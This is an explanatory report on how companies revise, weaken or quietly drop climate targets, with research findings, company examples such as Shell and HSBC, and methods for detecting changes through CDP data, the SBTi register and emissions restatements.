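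Changing which emissions a target covers can have a much larger effect than any change to its percentage. If a company emits 30 kt in Scopes 1 and 2 and 970 kt in Scope 3, and promises to halve the total, it has to cut 500 kt. If it then drops Scope 3 and promises an 80% cut in the rest, it has to cut only 24 kt. Callery also lists a less obvious version, in which a company sets its most aggressive targets for its smallest operations. A company that promised a 90% cut at offices emitting 5 kt and a 10% cut at factories emitting 95 kt could advertise the 90% target, even though the two promises together would cut its emissions by only 14%.

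A company can use offsets to weaken a target while making it look stronger. If it replaces a promise to halve its own emissions with a promise of "net zero", the stated cut rises from 50% to 100%. But if nothing limits its use of offsets, a company that originally emitted 100 kt could still emit 90 kt and buy credits to cover them. A rule that it must first cut its own emissions by 90% would leave only 10 kt to offset, so the limit on credits matters more than the words "net zero".

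### Callery and Kim's study of deceptive changes

In *Set & Done?*, Callery and Kim (2025) looked for companies that make their targets look stronger while loosening them, which they call a deceptive change. They were concerned with companies that raised the total percentage cut but pushed the deadline back so far that they had to do less each year, as in the change from 20% by 2020 to 30% by 2030. They used targets disclosed to CDP, which record the percentage cut, the baseline emissions and the target year separately, so a researcher can see which of these changed. The study covered 546 firms from 2011 to 2019, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Kim's university.

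They describe such changes as a form of decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. In the familiar form, a company adopts a policy and then neglects it, but here it also rewrites the policy. The company satisfies people who want a bigger number and gives itself more time to reach it, while leaving its factories largely unchanged.

Callery and Kim expected deceptive changes to be most common among companies with very small or very large targets, and the data fitted this prediction. A company with a small target is under pressure from investors and others to announce a bigger one. A company with a large target has already satisfied them, but it now has to reach the target, which may be getting expensive. Raising the percentage while delaying the deadline relieves both pressures.

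The left side of the U could simply reflect that companies with small targets have the most room to raise them. This doesn't explain the right side, where companies have the least room, so the result for large targets is better evidence for the theory.

Journal of Management Studies' *Do companies use long-term carbon targets to defer near-term action on emissions?*, Callery and Kim's own summary of their work, reports that ownership by long-term institutions and shareholder resolutions on climate made the pattern worse, while media scrutiny of climate performance made it milder. Callery and Kim argue that investors press companies about their stated policy, so a company can satisfy them with a new number, while media controversy draws attention to what the company actually does. Another possibility is that shareholders file resolutions at the companies already struggling most with their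 emissions, in which case the struggle might account for some of the deceptive changes.

After companies made a deceptive change, their near-term emissions rose significantly more than other companies' did. This is the main reason to call the pattern decoupling rather than long-term planning. A company with a serious plan for deep cuts by 2030 might make slow progress at first, but you wouldn't expect its emissions to grow faster than other companies'.

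An earlier conference paper, *Evolving Practices of Corporate Carbon Target Management* (Callery and Kim, 2023), covered all changed targets, deceptive or not. Callery and Kim found that companies changed roughly half of their active targets before the target year. Emissions tended to be higher after a change, especially one that lowered the required annual cut, but changes that raised the annual cut did not lower emissions. Callery and Kim connected this to companies adopting net-zero and science-based targets. Those companies used more offsets than others, and their emissions tended to rise in the following years. Kim has since told Fordham Now that companies in a newer study did not invest more in cutting carbon after strengthening their targets.

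The estimate that half of targets change is rough. Callery's 2021 slides report that more than half change from one year to the next, and at that rate few targets would stay unchanged for five years unless companies kept revising the same ones. The two figures probably count different kinds of change. Some earlier research cited in the same slides was more encouraging. Dahlmann and colleagues (2019) linked more ambitious and longer-term targets to lower emissions, and Freiberg and colleagues (2021) linked science-based targets to greater investment in emissions cuts.

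None of this shows that a company meant to deceive anyone. CDP's data contain the numbers a company reported but not the discussions that led to them, so the same deceptive change could have different motives. Some companies probably noticed that a later deadline would hide their slow progress. Others may have replaced a short-term target with a long-term one because standard-setters and investors were asking for long-term targets, and never calculated the annual effort.

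The rise in emissions doesn't establish intent either. A company about to open a large plant knows its emissions will rise, and may delay its target for that reason. The plant would then explain both the new deadline and the higher emissions. The delay would still weaken the target, but it wouldn't have caused the increase.

### Six revisions and the companies' own accounts

Callery and Kim's data end in 2019, and since then many companies have retreated more openly. Helen Tatlow, who leads data collection at Net Zero Tracker, gives six examples in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (2026). Tatlow argues that companies announce targets loudly and then revise them where only experts will look, using neutral words that hide the significance of the change.

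| Company | Old target | New target | Where Tatlow found the change | Company's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Net carbon intensity down 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, from 2016 | 15–20% by 2030, nothing for 2035 | Page 49 of a report | "updated", "retire" |
| Volvo Cars | CO2 per car down 75% by 2030, from 2018 | 65–75% by 2030 | Press release | "adjustment" |
| UBS | Net zero in Scopes 1 and 2 by 2025 | Net zero in Scopes 1 and 2 by 2035 | Page 44 of a report | "replaced" |
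| HSBC | Net zero in operations and supply chain by 2030 | Net zero by 2050, with a cut of about 40% by 2030 | Webpage | "revisited" |
| Wells Fargo | Net zero in financed emissions by 2050, with 2030 targets for several industries | None for financed emissions | Webpage | "discontinuing", "adjusting" |
| Tractor Supply | Down 20% by 2025 and 50% by 2030, net zero by 2040, from 2020 | None | News report | "withdraw" |

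The companies' own documents support Tatlow's point about neutral wording better than the point about obscure places. None of the six changes is clearly deceptive in Callery and Kim's sense, because no company raised its percentage while slowing the pace.

Shell's change to its 2030 target appears on page 49, in the chief executive's introduction and in the strategy summary. The introduction and summary both give the new range beside the old 20%, but neither mentions the 2035 target, which Shell retires in a single sentence on page 49. Shell (2024) opened its press release with progress on operational emissions and the new oil-products ambition, but Fortune's *Shell waters down its 2030 carbon reduction target* (2024) reported both the 2030 change and the retired 2035 target on the day Shell published them.

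Net carbon intensity measures the emissions associated with each unit of energy that Shell sells. Shell can lower it by selling more renewable power, even if it sells as much oil as before. Shell says it weakened its 2030 target because it now plans slower growth in power sales, having chosen to focus on commercial customers and a few markets. That reason is consistent with how the measure is calculated, and it means that the weaker target doesn't necessarily imply more emissions from oil and gas. But Shell changed the target because of a business decision, not because the old target contained an error. For 2035, Shell cited uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. That would have been a reason to introduce a range, as Shell did for 2030, but it doesn't by itself explain having no target.

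Shell had cut its carbon intensity by 6.3% in the seven years to 2023. Reaching a 20% cut by 2030 would have required about 2 percentage points a year from then on, more than twice its pace so far. Reaching 15% requires about 1.2 points a year.

**Volvo Cars.** Volvo Cars announced this change on 4 September 2024 in a public disclosure required by the EU's market-abuse rules, so it would be hard to call it hidden. Most of the text concerns a bigger retreat. The company had aimed to sell only fully electric cars by 2030, and now aims for 90–100% of its sales to be electric or plug-in hybrid. The new emissions range follows from that retreat. Volvo Cars also lowered its 2025 goal from a 40% cut to 30–35%, which Tatlow doesn't mention.

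Volvo's stated reasons for the change are slow construction of charging points, the withdrawal of government incentives in some markets and new tariffs on electric cars. Outsiders can check all of these, but not how much each one affected Volvo's sales. But Volvo Cars (2023) had published the 75% goal only nine months earlier. By the first half of 2024, about halfway through the 2018–2030 target period, emissions per car had fallen by 25%, a third of the promised cut.

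UBS's delay is the hardest of the six to classify. Its *Sustainability Report 2024* attributes the delay to the acquisition of Credit Suisse, which brought a larger property portfolio, and to a stricter definition of net zero in EU reporting rules. The new target requires UBS to cut emissions by at least 90% from 2023 levels before using carbon removal credits for the remainder. If UBS had planned to meet the 2025 target mostly with credits, the new target could require deeper cuts in its own emissions, but later. If it had planned to use few credits, the change only gives it ten more years.

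The acquisition is a good reason to recalculate the base year, but it doesn't obviously justify a ten-year delay. Combining the two banks also made early cuts easier. Emissions fell 35% in 2024, mainly because UBS consolidated its offices and bought more renewable electricity. Within a year of the baseline, the bank was more than halfway to its 57% interim target for 2030.

UBS calls the 2035 target "more ambitious", meaning more ambitious than the 2050 deadline in SBTi's method, but readers can easily lose track of that comparison. ESG Today's *UBS Pushes Back Net Zero Target by 10 Years* described the change accurately, but GreenTech Lead's *UBS strengthens sustainability leadership with $7.1 trillion ESG integration* later credited the bank with an "accelerated net-zero strategy" in its headline.

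Tatlow's list leaves out another change in the same report. UBS's asset-management division had aimed to align 20% of its assets with net zero by 2030, but UBS says plainly in the report that it has withdrawn this target while it reviews the combined business. At the end of 2024, the division classed 3.6% of its assets as having a net-zero ambition. That share somewhat understates its progress because UBS had not yet assessed the Credit Suisse portfolios, but the division was still far from its target.

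HSBC reported this change in its annual report as well as on the webpage where Tatlow found it, as Zawya's *HSBC pushes back ESG goal by 20 years* shows. The bank expected to cut its own operational emissions by more than 90% by 2030, but its suppliers had made slower progress, and it would have needed to "rely heavily on carbon offsets" to meet the original date. HSBC's *California AB 1305 compliance statement* (2025) uses the phrase "revisited our ambition" and refers to best practice on offsets. The Independent reported that the bank also blamed governments for lagging.

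The reason is fairly good, because poor-quality credits would not have cut the emissions of HSBC's suppliers. Still, the bank could have stopped relying on offsets and kept a demanding 2030 target for actual cuts. HSBC's *Sustainability FAQs* says the bank "expects" the 40% cut on its way to 2050, which is weaker than a promise, though Tatlow describes it as the bank's new reduction goal.

Operations and the supply chain account for only about 3% of HSBC's reported emissions, excluding its asset-management business, so a later change to its targets for financed emissions (those of the companies a bank finances) probably matters more. In November 2025, HSBC's *Net Zero Transition Plan 2025* (2025) replaced fixed 2030 targets for these emissions with ranges. HSBC said it wanted to stay in line with the science while being realistic about slow progress in some industries. The oil and gas target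 went from a 34% cut to a range of 14–30%, according to ESG News' *HSBC Shifts Climate Targets While Maintaining 2050 Net Zero Ambition*, so even the most demanding end of the range is weaker than the old target. According to HSBC's FAQs, financed oil and gas emissions were 38% below the baseline at the end of 2024. If all three figures use the same method and baseline, these emissions could rise by more than a third and still be within the range.

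**Wells Fargo.** The American bank kept a 2050 net-zero goal, but only for its own operations. In a statement dated 28 February 2025, published in *Sustainability* (2025), it discontinued its 2050 goal for financed emissions and its 2030 targets for particular industries. Smart Energy Decisions' *Wells Fargo Shifts Sustainability Strategy* (2025) reported the change within a week and listed aviation, cars, power, oil and gas, and steel among those industries. Tatlow found the statement inside a dropdown menu, which is a poor place for it, but the word "discontinuing" seems clear enough.

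Wells Fargo says its targets always depended on public policy, consumer behaviour and technology, and that many of the necessary conditions "have not occurred". This claim can be partly checked, and any bank's financed emissions do depend partly on such outside factors. But a bank also decides whom to lend to, and Wells Fargo could have kept a smaller target for the part of its financed emissions that it controls. Its statement mentions about $55 billion of outstanding commitments to oil, gas and pipeline companies and utilities.

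**Tractor Supply**, an American rural retailer, dropped its targets without giving a technical reason. Tatlow records the change as appearing in a news report, but Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company posted the statement on its own website, after weeks of online attacks on its policies by right-wing activists and others. In the statement of 27 June 2024, the company said it had disappointed customers and listed five changes. Most concerned diversity programmes and sponsorship, and the fifth was to withdraw its carbon goals and focus on land and water conservation.

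Tractor Supply had been strengthening its climate targets. It beat its intensity target, based on emissions per square foot, five years early and replaced it with absolute targets. In November 2023, it promised to submit new targets to SBTi that would hold it "accountable for more meaningful reductions", but it withdrew all of its carbon goals seven months later.

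## How often do climate targets change or vanish, and what does it cost the company?

Tatlow's six companies are examples of retreat, so they can't show how common it is. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) measures this by following a large group of targets that ended in 2020, including those companies stopped mentioning. About three in ten companies stopped reporting on their target without disclosing the outcome, and the researchers detected almost no penalty for companies that openly missed one.

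### What happened to the 2020 targets

Jiang and colleagues used companies' answers to CDP, which asks each year whether a company has an active target and how far along it is. They kept targets that covered more than 80% of a company's base-year Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ran more than three years from base year to target year. That left 1,041 companies, which produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

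They sorted the companies by the last thing each one reported about its target:

- 633 companies (61%) achieved it, meaning that they reported full progress or marked the target as achieved.
- 88 companies (8%) failed. They were still reporting on the target in 2021, when the 2020 results were due, and had not reached it.
- 320 companies (31%) had a target that disappeared. They last reported on it before 2021, when they had not yet met it, and then left it out of their answers.

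The last group doesn't include companies that stopped answering CDP altogether. A typical company in the group would have announced a 2020 target in 2016, reported progress for two years and then left the target out of its later CDP responses.

The 31% probably understates how many companies dropped a target. A company with several targets counted as a failure if any of them failed, and otherwise as a success if it met at least one. A company that met one 2020 target and quietly dropped another therefore counted as a success.

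The 61% may also be too high because the three-year minimum runs from the base year, not from the announcement. A company could have announced a target in 2019 with a 2010 base year, when it had already made most of the cuts. Companies also report their own progress, although Jiang and colleagues checked that companies that missed their targets had made smaller cuts than those that met them.

### Abandoned or replaced?

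Some companies that stopped reporting on a target had given up on it, and others had replaced it with a more ambitious one. Finnair seems to have done some of both. In 2017 the airline promised to cut its carbon intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair left this target out of its financial statements when 2020 arrived. By then it had promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. These targets are much more ambitious, but they don't show whether Finnair met the old one.

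As a group, companies whose targets disappeared had cut emissions about as much as companies that met theirs, as you'd expect if many had switched to harder targets. But they were also more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of these companies dropped their target in 2020.

For the absolute targets that disappeared, Jiang and colleagues compared each company's reported 2020 emissions with the level it had promised. They found that 63% of these targets would have been missed. They couldn't check the intensity targets because they didn't have the 2020 output or revenue figures.

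If 63% applied to all 320 companies, there would be about 200 hidden misses on top of the 88 open ones, and the true failure rate would be around 28%. This figure is rough, because a large acquisition could make a company look as if it had missed its target unless it had recalculated its base year. The pandemic probably had the opposite effect, by cutting emissions at companies that would otherwise have missed their targets.

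Some of these targets may also have vanished only from CDP. The researchers read sustainability reports for the failed companies but not for the 320, so a company that kept reporting on its target elsewhere would still count as having dropped it.

In countries that require environmental disclosure, targets disappeared at 34% of companies, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that companies elsewhere may be reporting successes that wouldn't survive scrutiny. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The count of open failures can be misleading. Among energy companies, only two openly missed a target, but about 39% had a target that disappeared.

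### Who noticed the failures

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed companies. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged missing their targets, and 16 of them said so plainly, with words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the other ten companies' reports had to compare the target with the result themselves. Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting a target, but none issued a press release about missing one.

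The media covered three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, compared with 48 of the successes. All three companies had plainly admitted in their own reports that they missed their targets. The researchers found no coverage of any disappeared target, but they searched headlines for words like "fail", "miss" and "short of", and not for any word meaning to drop or abandon a target, so they may have missed such coverage. The search would also have missed articles that mentioned a failure only in the body.

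The headlines about Kraft Heinz and FedEx mentioned their failed climate targets. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. But other news could easily have moved two share prices over a period that long, and large companies attract coverage and shareholder proposals anyway.

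Still, this gives companies an incentive to stay silent about failure. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that are open about failure more than those that hide it. In their data, 3 of the 16 companies that plainly admitted failure drew coverage, and none of the other 72 did. The risk of coverage is fairly small, though, since the researchers found no article about the failure at 13 of those 16 companies.

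Companies that change or drop a target without explaining why also deprive others of useful information. FedEx, by contrast, explained that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply. Trade publications reported this, so other companies could plan for the same problem.

### Penalties for missing, rewards for announcing

Jiang and colleagues looked for penalties in share prices and trading volumes over three-day windows around CDP's release of the results, the publication of sustainability reports and any news coverage. They also compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them on shareholder proposals, the tone of environmental news coverage and environmental scores from two ratings providers, MSCI and Asset4. They found no statistically significant penalty on any of these measures. When they split the failures by ambition, however, they found that MSCI gave lower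 scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

An earlier version of *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets* does not assume that every company that missed its target deserved a penalty. A company that narrowly misses a very demanding target may have done more for the climate than one that meets an easy target. But the paper found that ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, so excessive ambition probably doesn't explain the failures. It also tested whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports or had excused companies because of the pandemic, and neither explained the lack of a response.

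These results can't rule out a modest penalty, or a late one. Only 88 companies missed their targets, CDP gave investors the results in October 2021, and the data on ratings and news coverage end that year. The study also didn't look at lawsuits, lost customers or staff who left.

Companies did benefit from announcing the same targets. Both ratings providers raised their environmental scores, and long-term media sentiment improved. The media covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' outcomes. A company could apparently benefit from announcing a target and face no penalty when the target ended, which Jiang and colleagues call an opportunity for a "free lunch".

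The study found no significant share-price reaction to announcements, but it could test only 90 companies. A much larger follow-up, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five trading days, or about $24 million for a company worth $10 billion. The fall was larger for companies with more credible emissions reporting, such as those that had an outside firm check their figures. Companies with bigger falls later cut their emissions intensity more. Investors seem to have treated a credible target as a real cost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every target is an empty promise.

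Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect on share prices. Among American companies, pledges to cut emissions raised prices significantly and persistently, which they attribute to investors seeing less risk in those companies. They too found that companies cut emissions after making a pledge. Until someone reconciles the two price results, the evidence that announcing a target benefits a company comes mainly from ratings and media coverage.

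Companies can face consequences that these studies didn't measure. In 2024, SBTi removed more than 200 companies' net-zero commitments from its public list after 239 of 590 companies failed to submit plans within two years, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*. Executives may also lose pay if their bonuses depend on emissions. In the follow-up study, among companies whose shares fell on the announcement, only those that linked pay to environmental or social goals later cut their emissions intensity significantly.

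Investors say they now pay more attention when companies drop climate targets. In Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* (2026), several fund managers warn that dropping a target could affect how they vote and what they hold. One says that many investors use targets to decide which companies a fund may buy at all. If so, a company that drops its target could automatically lose some shareholders. Nobody has yet measured whether investors respond in these ways.

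### Changes in companies' own reports

Researchers at the University of St. Gallen, Chatham University and Cornell University used sustainability reports from 2010 to 2021, rather than CDP data, to track the targets of 105 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. More than half of the targets had been set in hindsight, changed or dropped. *Greenwashing at major US companies* (2026) puts the share of targets that were inconsistent over time, without explanation, at 55% overall and 74% in carbon-intensive industries.

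A target is set in hindsight if the company meets it in the year it is announced or within the next two years. Shifting means changing a target before its deadline, and disbanding means abandoning it early, often by replacing it with a new one without mentioning the old one. The researchers also counted unexplained changes to past emissions figures.

Companies with inconsistent targets had a 30% chance of meeting them, compared with 86% for companies with consistent ones. A company that expects to miss a target has more reason to change it, and a company can hardly meet a target it has disbanded, so the gap doesn't show that changing a target causes failure. The 55% also includes targets that companies tightened without explaining why. Judith Walls, one of the researchers, says stakeholders can understand a company changing course, for example after an acquisition, as long as it is open about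 the change.

The largest count, from Harvard, is *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026). It draws on the public reports of 2,986 companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly the whole American stock market by value. Of the companies that announced an emissions target between 2000 and 2024, 83% revised at least one before its target year. About 42% of the revisions made the target level less ambitious, 15% made it more ambitious and 44% left it the same.

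Those percentages measure only the target's level, not its deadline. The deceptive changes that Callery and Kim studied, which combined a bigger cut with a much later deadline, would count as more ambitious. Aldy and colleagues add that companies often "advance the target year" while keeping the level, but this could mean bringing the deadline forward or pushing it back. If they mean pushing it back, many of the 44% are weakenings too. Other apparent retreats may be harmless because, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity*, some reflect a revised definition of the target.

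A missed target may do little to limit a company's next promise. By Aldy and colleagues' calculations, the electric utility Xcel Energy missed a target to cut its emissions intensity by 7% by 2012 and another to cut its total emissions by 23% by 2017. In 2018 it promised an 80% cut by 2030.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Companies reporting 2020 targets to CDP | Companies that stopped reporting on an unmet target | 31% of companies |
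| University of St.Gallen | Targets of 105 S&P 500 companies, 2010–2021 | Unexplained inconsistencies, including targets set in hindsight | 55% of targets |
| Aldy and colleagues | Russell 3000 companies with a target, 2000–2024 | Any revision before the target year, in either direction | 83% of companies |

Much of the gap between 55% and 83% could come from counting companies instead of targets. If a company has five targets, each with an independent 30% chance of revision, it has an 83% chance of revising at least one. The Harvard database also covers 25 years and includes revisions that companies explained properly, which the St. Gallen researchers left out. Callery and Kim also count targets, and estimate from CDP data that companies change roughly half of their targets.

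Estimates of how often targets change also depend on the data source. Aldy and colleagues found that 58% of the Russell 3000 companies with active targets in 2023 had disclosed them only in their own documents, not through CDP. Companies that answer CDP may well be more careful with their targets than other companies. If so, studies based on CDP would understate how often targets change. The problem was smaller in the early 2010s, when CDP covered most of the American companies with targets.

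None of these figures measures the share of targets that companies weakened. To measure that, someone would have to convert each old and new target into tonnes, adjust for businesses bought and sold, and compare the targets year by year.

### Targets for 2030

Climate targets remain common, but there are some signs of decline. The Conference Board, an American business research group, found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025. The number of companies with targets in the Harvard database fell from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024, according to Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*.

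According to Tonello's *Emission Impossible*, from the Conference Board, 58% of S&P 500 companies with Scope 1 targets "reported flat or rising" Scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. The equivalent figure was 40% for companies with Scope 2 targets and 62% for those with Scope 3 targets.

The 58% doesn't measure how many companies have missed or changed their targets. Suppose a company promised to cut emissions from 100 kt in 2015 to 60 kt in 2030, reached 62 kt by 2021 and has stayed there. It counts towards the 58%, although it has nearly met its target. A company with the same target that went from 98 kt in 2021 to 95 kt now doesn't count, although it is far behind. The figure does suggest that many companies will soon have to choose between making steep cuts, missing their targets and revising them.

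In January 2026 the Conference Board also asked just over 50 sustainability executives at large American multinationals what would likely make their companies significantly adjust or delay a target. Cost, returns or capital allocation came first, at 55%, followed by changing regulation or disclosure rules at 45% and the readiness of technology at 37%. The press release calls cost the "top reason" for 55% of executives, but the percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could apparently pick several. The ranking is only a rough guide because the sample was so small, and the executives were predicting what their companies might do, not explaining changes already made.

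Some of these reasons are also easier for outsiders to check than others. A new disclosure rule is public, and it may require a company to recalculate a target without making the target easier to meet. Outsiders can often find out whether a technology is available, as with FedEx and aviation fuel. Claims about cost are harder to check because climate projects now compete for money with AI and other investments. A company that says an emissions cut has become too expensive may only mean that it would rather spend the money on something else.

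The report distinguishes a "feasibility reset", where the original assumptions no longer hold, from a "strategic retreat", where a company lowers its ambition or removes a target without a credible replacement plan. Either one weakens the target if it lets the same operations emit more. An outsider would need to know whether the company ever budgeted for the promised cuts to tell the two apart, and companies rarely publish that information.

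## Which disclosures show that a climate target has changed?

A company's latest sustainability report usually gives only its current target, so an outsider who suspects a revision has to compare it with an older version. The best sources are records the company can't easily rewrite, mainly its past answers to CDP, the Science Based Targets initiative's register and archived web pages. All of these records have gaps, and a company can sometimes loosen a target without the change appearing in any of them.

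### Comparing two CDP responses

CDP asks about each part of a target separately, so an outsider can compare a company's entries for the same target in different years by converting both into tonnes. Suppose a food manufacturer with a target for Scopes 1 and 2 gave these answers in 2023 and 2026. The reader has to calculate the 2030 limit.

| Entry | 2023 response | 2026 response |
|---|---|---|
| Base year | 2019 | 2019 |
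| Base-year emissions | 200 kt | 230 kt |
| Promised cut by 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| 2030 limit | 120 kt | 138 kt |
| Latest year's emissions | 170 kt | 161 kt |
| Reported cut so far | 15% | 30% |

The company makes the same promise in both responses and reports twice as much progress in the second, but its emissions fell by only 9 kt between the two. The cut would be 19.5% against the old base-year figure, so about a third of the reported progress depends on the 30 kt that the company added to its 2019 figure.

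Suppose a note in the company's sustainability report gives two reasons for raising the base-year figure. The company bought a bakery that emitted 20 kt in 2019, and it discovered 10 kt of refrigerant leaks missed that year. The bakery's emissions are in the latest figure, so they belong in the base year too. Adding them gives a base of 220 kt and a cut of 27%. The leaks are harder to judge. If the company has since repaired its equipment, the 30% cut is real. If it still leaks 10 kt a year and left that out of the latest figure, it emits 171 kt and has cut emissions by about 26%.

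Figures for the years in between can help settle this. Equipment that leaked in 2019 was probably still leaking in 2022, so an honest correction should normally raise the 2022 figure too. If a company corrects only its base year, its apparent cut grows and its 2030 limit becomes looser, in this case by 6 kt. If a faulty meter had instead understated every year by the same proportion, correcting all the years would leave the percentage cut unchanged.

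If a company restates last year's emissions upward, this year's figure looks better by comparison, but the company's progress since the base year stays the same. Readers therefore have to check which year a restatement applies to before concluding that it affects a target.

CDP doesn't require companies to restate anything. Its technical note *Restatements* (2024) calls restating old emissions "not strictly necessary" and allows it for up to five past years. The manufacturer's 2026 response covers 2025, so it could restate 2020 to 2024 but not 2019. Its new base-year figure would appear in its answers about the target, but the yearly emissions would not have a matching correction.

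Under the note, a company that buys a business and has the data can also choose either to restate the previous year to include that business or to compare its new total with the old figure and name the acquisition as the reason for the rise. Two companies that make identical purchases could therefore report very different year-on-year changes. A company that can't gather the data in time may leave the new business out for the first year.

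Many targets never appear in CDP's public data. Aldy and colleagues point out that CDP first decides which companies to survey. Each company then decides whether to answer and whether to let CDP publish the answer. If a target is missing from the public data, an outsider should check the company's own reports before concluding that the company dropped it.

### Reading the company's own explanation

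Companies can revise their recalculation policies as well as their targets, so the old and new policies are worth comparing. A company that raised its significance threshold from 5% to 10% could sell a larger source of emissions without having to recalculate its baseline.

Restatement notes usually appear under the emissions table or in an appendix on methods. A good note gives the old figure, the new figure and how many tonnes each cause added or removed. If a note gives only a vague reason, such as "improved data quality", readers can't tell how much of the change came from each cause.

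These notes don't show when a company should have recalculated its base-year emissions but didn't. To find such cases, an outsider has to start with the list of businesses bought and sold in the company's annual report. If the company sold a large factory but left its base-year emissions unchanged, that suggests it skipped a recalculation. The outsider also needs an estimate of the factory's emissions to know whether the sale passed the threshold for recalculating.

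The wording of a target also needs checking, because a company can add conditions without changing any number, and a comparison of CDP figures would miss them. Aldy and colleagues quote a promise by Constellation Energy, an American power company, to generate only carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". A company that adds such a phrase to a later version of its target has made its promise less binding.

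### Targets missing from the SBTi register

SBTi's public register lists companies that have promised to set a target and companies whose targets SBTi has approved. Until February 2023, SBTi deleted companies from the register if they failed to get a target approved within two years of promising one. Its downloadable file kept no record of them.

This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain after the failures have gone. Suppose 100 companies promised to set targets, SBTi deleted 25 that never did, and 60 of the remaining 75 had their targets approved. The success rate calculated from the register would be 80%, when the real rate was 60%.

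Kaspereit (2025), in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, recovered the deleted companies from monthly copies of the register in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, dated September 2015 to September 2024. A study that uses only the current register could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. Kaspereit classified 10 of 20 earlier studies of science-based targets as having this survivorship bias.

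SBTi now keeps these companies in its data and marks them "commitment removed", a practice it began in February 2023 for near-term targets and in March 2024 for long-term ones. If a company later gets a target approved, its status changes to "target set", so an older copy of the register may be the easiest way to find out that its commitment once lapsed. According to *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard* (Frerichs, 2026), SBTi planned to add separate statuses for commitments and targets, with reasons, on 24 September 2026. How much this helps will depend on how specific the reasons are.

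Inconsistent company names can make climate targets hard to find. The ride-hailing firm Intelligent Apps GmbH appears in SBTi's data under its brand name, FREENOW, so someone searching for the legal name could wrongly conclude that it had no target. Kaspereit combined software with manual checks to match about 83% of the names to a financial database.

The register doesn't help with targets that SBTi never checked. For those, an outsider can look for archived copies of the company's climate page. A copy with the old target and a later one with the new target show roughly when the company changed it. However, the archive may have saved the page only a few times, or missed text that a visitor has to click to open.

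Others have already done some of this comparison, which can save an outsider a lot of work. Net Zero Tracker's dataset covers net-zero targets back to 2015, and 709 trained volunteers helped compile it from public documents. Market Business News reports that Harvard's database of Russell 3000 companies also lets users compare a company's past targets and download the records. Both help users find a change, but users still have to read the original documents to learn whether an acquisition or a new method explains it.

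### How often companies restate their emissions

American companies often restate their past emissions, and they raise the old figures more often than they lower them. Lauren Cohen and Ethan Rouen of Harvard Business School and Kunal Sachdeva of the University of Michigan found this by comparing S&P 500 companies' successive reports. Cohen and Rouen write that 74% of the companies revised their emissions data at least once in reports from 2010 to 2020. In a summary, they put the emissions that went unreported at more than 135 million tons.

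Other accounts of the research give different numbers, partly because they count disclosures instead of companies. An early version, Cohen and Rouen (2025), examined 900 disclosures from 276 companies and found that the companies eventually restated 60% of them. *Nature Climate Change* published the study in November 2025. Harvey (2025), in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions*, reported that the published version used reports by 724 companies from 2010 to 2024, and that companies had later altered 58% of the estimates.

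The two periods may be compatible. A researcher needs several years of later reports to see whether a company revised its 2020 figure, so a study of emissions up to 2020 could well use reports up to 2024.

The tonnages also differ between versions. The early version reports 265 million tons of understated emissions, more than twice the amount companies overstated. Subtracting the overstatements would leave a little over 132 million tons, so the figure of 135 million may be a net total. The share of disclosures that companies revised hardly changes between versions.

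These numbers don't measure how many companies made a target easier to meet. A company that revised its reported 2016 emissions upward in 2018 is counted as having revised its data, but if its target's base year was 2010, the revision didn't affect the target. To count the companies that made a target easier, a researcher would have to match each restatement to a target's base year and check whether the company also corrected its later emissions.

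### What the threat of regulation did

In March 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator, asked for public comment on climate disclosure, and companies began to expect mandatory rules. In *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures*, Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues (2025) tested whether this made companies correct old figures. They compared the Scope 1 emissions that companies reported for the same year in successive CDP questionnaires, and counted a restatement when a figure changed by at least 5%.

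The sample covers 439 public and 108 private American companies from 2011 to 2023. Public companies restated in 2.6% of the years studied before the SEC's request and in 12.2% from 2021 to 2023. The rate for private companies, which the SEC doesn't oversee, rose from 1.7% to 4.1%. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, the researchers estimated that the request made public companies about 6 percentage points more likely to restate in a given year.

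In January 2023, CDP began letting companies restate up to five past years, more than it had allowed before. This may have produced some of the later restatements. But the change applied to private companies as well, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between the groups.

The rates are far below the 58% in *Nature Climate Change*, mainly because the studies count different things. Aobdia and colleagues record whether a company made a large restatement of its Scope 1 emissions in a particular year, using only what the company entered in CDP's form. Cohen and colleagues count an estimate as revised if the company changed it in any later report.

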